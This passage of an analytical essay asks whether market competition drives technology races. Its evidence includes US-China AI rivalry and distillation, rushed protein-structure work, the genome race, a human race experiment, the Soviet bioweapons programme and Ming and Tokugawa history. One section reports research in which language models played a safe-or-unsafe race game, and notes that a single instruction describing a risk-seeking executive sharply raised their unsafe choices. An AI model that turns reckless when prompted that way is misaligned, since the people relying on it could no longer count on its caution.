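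The two countries also disagree about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the American government considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several reasons.

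If Chinese models improve mainly because their developers can learn from American ones through distillation, American companies are partly setting the pace for both countries, and China would slow down if they did. The accusation that Chinese developers rely on distillation is therefore hard to reconcile with the common American argument that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese developers could overtake a rival that paused. In either case, being able to copy the leader cheaply reduces both the risk of falling behind and the advantage of leading.

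### A mixed economy with one party in charge

By late 2026, there was good evidence that Chinese AI companies were racing, both with one another and with American ones. The evidence that the Chinese state was racing to AGI was much weaker, though the state clearly wanted strong AI companies and independence from American chips. Neither is strong evidence about a world without capitalism, because China's AI companies also compete in markets. Alibaba has shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Chinese AI companies fought a price war in 2024. China had no comparable private sector during the Great Leap Forward or when it built its first nuclear bombs, but the Leap was about grain and steel, and the bombs were a response to a capitalist rival.

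China is a better test of whether state control can restrain a race. The Party can delay a product, as it did with Ernie Bot, and it could probably order Alibaba and DeepSeek to stop training larger models more easily than an American president could stop OpenAI. So far it has used this power mostly to control models' output. If the Party came to see AGI as a threat to its rule, it could act without persuading investors or winning a vote, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the Americans to stop too.

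## Races without profit or war: scientific priority and laboratory games

China's AI companies compete for customers, and its government competes with a foreign power. Most university scientists do neither, yet many of them worry that someone else will publish their discovery first. Records in one branch of biology are detailed enough to show how this competition affects the work. Researchers have also set up small artificial races and paid strangers to take part.

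### Credit for being first

Scientists often fight bitterly over who discovered something first, and in 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that the rules of science explain this better than the character of scientists. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz quarrelled for years over calculus, and Charles Darwin was distraught when Alfred Wallace sent him a manuscript very like his own unpublished theory. Merton noticed that modest people also got into these disputes, and that friends with nothing to gain often fought hard on a discoverer's behalf.

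Scientists are supposed to be original and to give their findings away. Since nobody can charge others for using a theorem, Merton thought a discoverer's only remaining property right was recognition, which goes mainly to the first person to publish. Recognition can bring prizes, grants and jobs, and sometimes a law or a disease named after the discoverer. If Merton was right, a race needs only several people working on the same problem and colleagues who give most of the credit to whoever publishes first.

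*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) quotes Darwin's complaint that naming species after their first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". It also cites a 1974 survey in which nearly two-thirds of scientists said a rival had beaten them to a result at least once.

### Important proteins and hurried work

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein looked for the same haste in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team grows crystals of a protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model to the resulting pattern. Journals won't publish the paper until the team uploads its structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database therefore holds dates and quality scores for thousands of very similar projects.

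In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project that a rival may be working on too. Suppose a protein structure would earn 80 units of credit if published now, or 90 after a few more months of work. A scientist with no rivals would wait. But if there is a one-in-four chance that a rival will publish in the meantime, and the runner-up gets half the credit, waiting is worth 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 45, or about 79, so publishing now is better. If the protein were twice as important, all the credit would double and the decision would stay the same. But more important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to do their worst work on the most important ones.

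To test this, they had to estimate how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts that researchers would have known at the time, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how highly its paper would rank in citations over the first three years. The predictions explained only about 18% of the variation, but they didn't depend on the quality of the finished work.

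They counted a project as a race if a second team had uploaded a structure of the same protein before the first team's data became public. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the upload, which leaves out the often slow work of growing crystals. Their quality index combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data contained, how well the model fitted data the team had set aside for checking, and how many of its bond angles were implausible.

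The sample contained 20,434 proteins, each the first of its kind in the database, including 16,215 from ordinary university and company laboratories. Among those, Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were in a race about 10% of the time, against 6% for the others. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Drug designers generally need to see details of 2.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) or smaller, and about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures didn't meet that standard.

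Adjusting for protein size, which is a good guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap probably doesn't exist mainly because important proteins are harder to solve. A gap also remained between important and unimportant proteins from the same lead scientist, so it can't be entirely due to careless scientists choosing important proteins. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

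The most convincing comparison is with scientists who had less reason to race. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded "structural genomics" groups have been systematically solving protein structures to build a catalogue for others to use. They published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, while other laboratories published on 83%. The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but on important ones the genomics groups took slightly longer than usual while the others hurried. Using the genomics groups as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortens the work on an important protein by over four months and lowers the quality of that work by 0.4 standard deviations.

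That estimate is probably conservative, because it attributes to competition none of the fall in quality that the genomics groups also showed on important proteins. Their quality fell somewhat, perhaps because those proteins were harder or because the groups cared a little about priority. The genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. They wanted to release their data quickly, but they didn't hurry more on proteins likely to attract rivals.

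Governments also pay for much of the research in university laboratories, so public money doesn't explain why the genomics groups behaved differently. Their members had less to gain by being first. If a government nationalised AI laboratories but promoted whichever team finished first, much of the pressure to race would probably remain.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Those who imagined more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. In the protein data, later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment. This repetition has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

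### The cost of coming second

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how much scientists lose by finishing second, using 1,611 protein races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had finished their work before either knew the result. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, which gave it about 44% of the pair's total. It was also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. Editors' preference for novelty seems to account for most of the penalty, since the gap in citations shrank to 4% after adjusting for the journal.

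Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer. But 85% of the losing projects were still published, so these contests were far from winner-take-all.

The 822 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected, on average, a 27% chance that a rival would publish first while a finished paper was under review. The database suggests about 3%. Respondents also expected the loser to receive 59% fewer citations. In the earlier example, a 27% chance of losing 59% of the credit makes waiting worth about 76, so the scientist should publish now for 80. If the loss is really 21%, waiting is worth about 85 even with the same 27% chance, so the scientist should take the extra months.

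OpenAI's founders overestimated DeepMind, and the leaders of the Manhattan Project overestimated Germany. The biologists made a similar mistake, though they had far more past races to learn from. Their field is secretive, and 80% of those surveyed rarely or never circulated findings before publication. Some journals now offer a grace period during which they will consider a paper even if a rival has already published the same result. This reduces the advantage of coming first without requiring rivals to agree on a pace.

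### The public genome project and Celera

Governments and charities paid for the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion letters of human DNA by 2005. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it in three years and sell access to its database.

Within days, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, sharply increased its funding so that the Sanger Centre near Cambridge could sequence a third of the genome. That autumn, the leaders of the American part of the project moved the finishing date up to 2003 and added the goal of a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 they moved the draft's deadline up to the spring of 2000.

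The public scientists had no profits to protect, and they released their data within 24 hours. They feared that Celera would patent genes and restrict access to its results, and that Congress would stop funding work a company promised to do faster. In the race models' terms, they had high enmity towards a commercial winner, even though Celera's success would have given the world much of what they were trying to produce.

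The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000. The public project had accepted a rougher result to keep up, and its draft had about 150,000 gaps. It then went back and did the careful work, and the finished version it described in 2004 had 341 gaps. A developer might not be able to go back and fix its work after deploying a dangerous AI.

Some of the acceleration might have happened without Celera. Perkin-Elmer sold its new automated sequencing machines to both sides, and John Sulston and Robert Waterston, two leaders of the public effort, had proposed a faster and rougher approach in the mid-1990s. But the timing of the new deadlines strongly suggests that Celera's entry sped up the slower public project, which gives the market claim some support. However, the public scientists were racing to keep the genome out of a company's control, which is hard to describe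 as a profit motive.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment in which two researchers recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed it. The researchers paired the players and asked each to act as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half.

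The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end, so nobody knew in advance which would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Each round also paid a small amount:

| Player's choice | Payment if the rival chooses Safe | Payment if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
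| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only winners, including players who tied, risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With the 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40% chance of losing everything.

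From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting any data, the researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to gamble would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but neither prediction held.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. Most clearly, players were much more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

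The evidence that players take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appears when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it is statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. The evidence that players copy a rival's risky choice is stronger, although the researchers caution that neither pattern establishes cause and effect.

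A bigger problem is that choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 units more than choosing Safe in every round, whatever the rival did, so some people would probably have chosen it without any competition. No group played without a rival, so the experiment can't measure how much having a rival changed people's choices.

Suppose a lone player were certain of the 100-unit prize and earned 1 unit for each Safe round and 2.4 for each Unsafe one. Over nine rounds with a 60% maximum risk, always choosing Safe would bring 109 units, while always choosing Unsafe would bring about 49 on average. At a 10% maximum, both would bring about 109. A lone player who understood the odds would therefore have good reason to stay safe at the higher maximums, where the real players chose Unsafe more than half the time. Rivalry probably explains part of this, and the extra payment that players could see in every round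 may also have contributed. Since players behaved almost identically at 60% and 90%, many probably weren't calculating the risk very carefully.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

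Each model also played more uniformly than the human players. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of cases, and the two Claude models nearly always followed one of two patterns that began with a Safe round. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

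A short instruction describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that received this test. Adding competitors had no such consistent effect. GPT-5-nano, for example, chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They don't report results from this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

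The models had no salaries or careers to protect, and some were much more reckless than others with identical payoffs, so it is hard to argue that payoffs alone determine how a player behaves. But when a model becomes reckless after reading one sentence, its behavior mostly reflects its training and instructions, which makes it poor evidence of what independent rivals would do in another kind of society.

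### How far these races are from a market

The human players had presumably learned about competition long before the experiment. About 44% were South African and 11% Polish, so most came from countries with market economies, and the instructions told them to act as companies. The language models had learned from text written largely by people in such countries. Players told to act as government ministries might have chosen differently with the same payoffs. Still, a bonus of at most £5 for the whole experiment was enough to make many people accept a large risk of losing their winnings.

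Scientists' careers are also more closely tied to markets than they first appear. *Incentives in Science* (Stein, 2024) presents science as a non-market system in which credit motivates people. But Hill, Stein's co-author, told Kellogg Insight (2025) about wanting "credit that I can turn into salary from a university". A defender of the market claim could reasonably call that credit a delayed wage. Priority can also bring in money more directly. When Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over who had discovered HIV, royalties from a blood test were at stake, and the American and French governments had to help settle the dispute.

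But scientists were hurrying to be first even before universities competed for them in a modern job market. In January 1610, Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. He published the discovery in March, in a book that included observations less than two weeks old, and named the moons after the Medici, the ruling family of Florence, who soon gave him a post at court. Later that year, he used anagrams to announce what he had seen around Saturn and at Venus, so that he could prove he had been first without telling rivals what he had found. His reward came from a ruler's patronage, and it was enough to make him hurried and secretive. Florence was a commercial city, though, so this is not a case from a world without markets.

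Credit alone seems to produce a fairly mild race. Protein researchers cut a few months from projects that lasted well over a year, and none had to raise billions of dollars to keep competing. The public genome project, already large and expensive, changed its deadlines much more when a well-funded company threatened to finish first.

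## Biological weapons: one side stops, the other speeds up

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. Within about two years, the Soviet government secretly decided to expand its own programme. The Soviet Union sped up after its main rival dropped out, unlike the structural biologists and genome scientists, who hurried because they thought a rival might finish first.

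### Why the United States stopped

The programme had just reached fruition after 25 years when Nixon stopped it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, so technical failure wasn't the reason. But it was hard for generals to plan a battle around biological weapons, because germs take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic might spread to the side that started it.

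The United States also didn't need biological weapons to deter a biological attack. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled Nixon saying that the country would respond to one with nuclear weapons. Truman had rejected a similar argument against the hydrogen bomb, but it was easier to accept in 1969 because biological weapons added much less to a nuclear arsenal than hydrogen bombs did.

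Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, visited Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls a colonel there telling him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons as a strategic weapon. The colonel was recommending anthrax, but Meselson thought its low cost was a reason to stop. Few countries could afford a nuclear arsenal, and by perfecting a cheap substitute the United States would show many others how to threaten it. Meselson took his case to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague. A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended giving up the weapons.

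Nixon's formal order, the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), separated biological weapons from chemical ones, which the army kept. Research on defences against germs also continued. Britain had given up its biological weapons without announcing it, probably in the late 1950s.

Two capitalist states therefore abandoned a weapon without waiting for their main rival to do the same. In the moratorium model's terms, they were in the "safe harmony" region, where a state holds back whatever its rival does. This shows that a market economy doesn't force a government to pursue every weapon it can build. It shows less about whether a government can restrain private companies, because the army ran the American programme. Nixon didn't have to overrule investors who expected to profit from it, and the government could convert the laboratories at Fort Detrick to cancer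 research.

### A treaty without inspections

In July 1969, Britain proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, forbids members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction.

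The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote the most detailed history of the Soviet programme, said in a University of Maryland (2013) presentation that the British draft had included verification and a ban on research, and that the two superpowers removed both. The Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspectors, and American officials could accept a weak treaty more easily because they had already decided they didn't want the weapons. Inspection would also have been difficult, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory.

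The convention came into force in March 1975. The Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons, although it had been developing them since 1928 and was by then building a much larger programme.

### The scientists and the generals

*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent more than a decade researching their history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, and interviewed many of the programme's former scientists. Parts of their account are inference, because Russia still keeps the military's records secret and none of the scientists had been senior enough to know how the leadership made its decisions.

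In the late 1960s, some officials in the Soviet Defence Ministry thought that the country's biological weapons programme was ineffective and that its growing nuclear arsenal made the programme unnecessary. These were close to Nixon's reasons for ending the American programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes the Soviet decision to expand instead largely to two people. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the programme, wanted to save it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money for genetics, a field that Soviet leaders had suppressed until 1964 in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko.

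In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Party's Central Committee that the new science of genetic engineering was vital to national defence. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who later defected, heard from friends that the letter was modelled on an early appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody at the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that he had done more than anyone to win over the leadership.

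Leonid Brezhnev, the Party leader, usually left military questions to the generals, so Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the main decision. A secret decree in 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that would do much of the work. It eventually had about 45 institutes and factories. Around 15% of the work at its institutes was in fact civilian, which gave them a cover story. Staff with a higher clearance were told that they were developing defences, and only a few were cleared to know about the weapons. At one institute with 4,200 employees, 30 people had that clearance, although one senior scientist said that anybody but a child could have guessed the purpose.

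Ovchinnikov got the genetics research he wanted, since a public decree in 1974 also promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Smirnov kept command of a larger programme until 1985. How the country benefited is less clear. Seth Carus, an expert on biological warfare, notes in a *Book review* of the history that almost nothing is known about the weapons' military role. In 2013 Leitenberg still listed the intended enemy as an unresolved question. Some of the scientists thought it was China, while Zilinskas suggests that the generals might have used germs against Americans who survived a nuclear war. An army that urgently needed a weapon would probably have left clearer signs of what it was for. The programme looks more like the work of organisations that gained from it and had no parliament or newspaper to question them.

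### What Soviet officials believed about the Americans

Soviet officials had several chances to learn that the United States had stopped. Reporters watched the army dispose of its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation around former weapons laboratories that were to become cancer research centres. The conversion had hardly begun, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

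The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude, and the KGB never gave them any evidence. One popular theory was that the Pentagon had moved the work to universities and private companies. This was false but hard to disprove, because so much American research took place outside the government. A market economy may have made Nixon's promise harder to verify, but it didn't stop him from keeping it.

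American intelligence gave the Soviets another reason for doubt. From about 1965, the FBI and the army used double agents to mislead them about American research on germ weapons. After Nixon's announcement, the agents added that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The operation ended in mid-1971, after a State Department official who had heard about it alerted the White House. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, and Leitenberg called it "inconceivably stupid". But Leitenberg also said in a presentation that none of the available Politburo documents mentions the deception and that no former Soviet official he and Zilinskas interviewed had heard of it, so it may have had no effect.

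According to Zilinskas, the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the Americans had stopped, but they didn't necessarily pass this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help the generals get money. Anyone who did know could see an opportunity, because a country with secret, advanced germ weapons could surprise enemies who had no defence against them. Ovchinnikov's warning didn't depend on what the Americans were doing then, since he probably argued that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering for weapons in the future.

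These motives are hard to separate. Officials who feared that the Americans were cheating, or would soon start again, were racing much as the Manhattan Project's leaders were when they overestimated Germany, but that doesn't describe officials who knew the Americans had stopped and wanted to take advantage of it. The Soviet programme shows that a planned economy can expand a weapons programme after its rival stops, and that a rival's restraint doesn't end a race if the other side doesn't believe it. It is weaker evidence that fear of the rival drove the expansion, because money and careers would also explain much of it.

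### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Soviet officials said the victims had caught it from infected animals and contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city.

Meselson, who had advised against the American weapons ten years earlier, tried for years to investigate. In 1988, two Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in the United States, and he and several colleagues thought it was plausible but needed more evidence. They could finally work in Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so they used a list compiled to compensate the families, pathologists' notes, gravestones and interviews with relatives.

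In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. They mapped where the patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. All but six of those they could place had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

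The researchers worked out that the victims were exposed on Monday 2 April. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to the laboratory, starting that morning. Between then and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases lay along the wind's path, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

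According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened, and doctors might have saved more people if they had known. Boris Yeltsin had been the region's Party chief in 1979. In May 1992, as Russia's president, he said the KGB had admitted that the military was responsible. Secrecy protected the programme from the people it had harmed, as it had with the pollution of the Techa River.

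Sverdlovsk was about as strong a warning as anyone could expect under a treaty without inspectors, yet it took 15 years and the collapse of the Soviet Union for independent scientists to publish proof that anthrax had escaped from a military site. Even that did not prove a violation, because the convention allows work on vaccines, which is what officials at the laboratory said they had been doing.

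### Would inspections have helped?

The prospect of inspections seems to have worried Soviet leaders more than the convention did. By November 1986, negotiators were discussing a separate treaty on chemical weapons that would let foreigners visit Soviet sites. Leitenberg found that the Politburo, expecting such visits, began setting deadlines for destroying its biological stockpiles and the equipment for filling weapons. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued.

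Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, uses Kremlin papers to describe the Soviet response. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the diplomats backed down. After the American and British ambassadors protested that May, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

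British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived, even though their hosts lied to them. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992, and Russia promised that September to open its military laboratories but never did. Russian officials demanded access to American laboratories in return and argued about definitions until the process collapsed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

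Inspections can therefore expose a lie, but only if a government lets the inspectors in. Countries spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, and the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials said the system would not catch cheats and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The second objection was partly about protecting drug companies, so in this case private industry made restraint harder.

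Promises may still hold when nobody can check them. The United States and Britain gave up their weapons before any treaty required it, and there is no good evidence that either secretly went back to them. Without inspections, however, a government could cheat for nearly two decades, and honest governments had no way to prove they were telling the truth.

### A weapon that was easy to give up

Nixon's decision is a poor guide to what governments would do about AI, because he gave up so little. The United States already relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, and no American company depended on selling biological weapons. Frontier AI already earns billions of dollars, and some leaders believe that AGI would decide which country dominates the others. The convention also bans only hostile uses of biology, so countries could go on competing in medicine and farming. A limit on how quickly AI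 improves, by contrast, would restrict useful technology along with dangerous technology.

The Soviet decision may be more relevant. Some Defence Ministry officials doubted that germ weapons were worth having, and the government still broke a treaty for years to develop them. A government that expected AGI to be decisive would have a much stronger reason to cheat. But it would need enormous data centres, which are harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory presented as a vaccine plant.

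## States with few rivals: Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and two centuries of data

Nixon could give up germ weapons because the United States still had nuclear ones. Ming China and Tokugawa Japan, by contrast, neglected important technologies because for a long time no foreign power could take advantage. These two cases come closest to testing whether racing depends more on the number of independent powers than on how each runs its economy.

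### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming court sent seven fleets under Admiral Zheng He to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried more than 27,000 people, whereas Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with about 90. The Yongle emperor had seized the throne from his nephew, and he wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him and send tribute. No other state had a navy that could challenge his.

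The court could therefore stop the voyages when it lost interest. Yongle's successor cancelled them in 1424, and the next emperor allowed only one more, which ended in 1433. Officials complained about the cost and resented the palace eunuchs, including Zheng He, who ran the fleets. Merchants on the coast would have kept sailing, but the Ming had banned private overseas trade in 1371 and didn't relax the ban until 1567.

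The voyages were expensive displays, so a government with naval rivals might have cancelled them too. Ming policy on land is more informative. The Mongols captured an emperor in battle in 1449, and the government spent heavily on armies and walls to keep them out. In the 1520s, soon after clashing with Portuguese ships, it began copying Portuguese cannon. The same state, with much the same economy, improved the weapons it needed against its enemies but neglected ocean-going ships when it had no enemy at sea.

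### Did Japan give up the gun?

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. By the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, about 30% of its soldiers belonged to firearm units. Tokugawa Ieyasu won the civil wars and founded a military government, the shogunate, which ruled from 1603 to 1867.

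Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the next part of the story famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin wrote that the Japanese turned away from guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than 200 years. In his account, warriors disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and the country was hard enough to invade that it could safely go along with them. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". In *A Giant Step Back*, the historian Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved Perrin's larger point, that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life.

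Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?* that Japanese historians reject much of the story. The 1588 order to disarm the villages listed guns, but officials mainly wanted to stop villagers from carrying swords, which marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. Villagers in the main parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after Perrin's turning point. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had only 200.

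Gun-making did decline, but later than Perrin's date suggests. The smiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than 500 a year by about 1700. The shogunate had restricted who could make and buy guns since 1607, and it paid some smiths a stipend whether or not they made any, so that they wouldn't sell to unauthorised customers. Japanese smiths were still making matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, long after European armies had replaced them.

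Alexander Astroth, quoted in the blog post *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), argues that the shogunate deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of guns, though peace alone might explain the decline. The shogunate had good reason to do so, because Japan still contained more than 200 lords with their own soldiers, some of them former enemies. It kept these potential rivals from arming against one another or against itself, but didn't entirely succeed. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade and set up a gun works at home.

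Both explanations depend on the lack of a foreign threat, since a government that expected an invasion could hardly have discouraged its own gunsmiths. Japan had sophisticated markets, including a rice exchange in Osaka where merchants traded something very like modern futures contracts, so a lack of markets doesn't explain why it had no arms race.

### Foreign pressure in the nineteenth century

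The Qing dynasty, which replaced the Ming in 1644, destroyed China's last dangerous rival on the steppe in the 1750s. The historian Tonio Andrade, in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), links the long peace that followed to the stagnation of Chinese weapons. Britain attacked in 1839 with steamships and better guns, and won within three years.

News of the defeat reached Japan through merchants in Nagasaki. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated European guns and drill to officials near the capital. The Saga domain, which helped guard Nagasaki, built a furnace for casting iron cannon in 1850. American warships under Commodore Perry arrived in July 1853, and within months the shogunate lifted a ban on building large ships that had stood for more than two centuries. Lords began buying foreign rifles and steamers. Two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the overthrow of the Tokugawa in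 1868, and the new government adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army".

Some Japanese officials and lords had begun to hurry before any foreign fleet threatened them directly, because they had learned what one had done to China. This is good evidence that rivalry drove the change, since Japan's economic system was much the same in 1853 as in 1839.

China had suffered the defeat itself, yet it responded more slowly. It founded most of its modern arsenals and shipyards in the 1860s, after a second lost war and an enormous rebellion. In 1877 officials bought the country's first commercial railway, near Shanghai, from its British owners and tore it up. Japan destroyed China's northern fleet in 1895. A foreign threat evidently doesn't make every government race immediately, particularly if powerful people at home expect to lose from the new technology.

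### Europe's rival states

Several historians think Europe overtook China partly because European states had many rivals close by. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that European rulers who stifled trade or invention risked losing people and revenue to their neighbours. Columbus, for example, got money from Spain after Portugal turned him down, while a Chinese admiral whose emperor refused him had no other emperor to ask.

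Joel Mokyr emphasises resistance to new technology. People who have invested in the old way of doing things try to get the government to block a new one, and in a large empire a single decision can block it everywhere. On a divided continent, a government that blocks a new technology falls behind those that don't. Mokyr adds that Europe's thinkers shared a language, Latin, and wrote to one another across borders, so they could flee a hostile ruler without losing their audience.

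In *Escape from Rome* (2019), Walter Scheidel asks why Europe stayed divided. Rome at its height ruled about four-fifths of Europe's people, and no later state held a similar share for long. China kept reuniting, partly, Scheidel argues, because defence against the steppe required large armies under one command. He thinks modern growth depended on Europe not being reunited under an empire like Rome's.

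The timing fits this argument poorly. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, but Britain did not industrialise until the eighteenth. By the rough test Foote proposed for evolution, a lag of 1,300 years suggests that division was far from enough. India also had competing states for much of its history, and Maya cities fought one another for centuries with little change in their weapons. Song China, which used gunpowder weapons, printing and the compass, was mostly under one government, although it faced powerful northern enemies. Supporters can reply that rivalry was necessary but not sufficient, which is a weaker claim and much harder to test.

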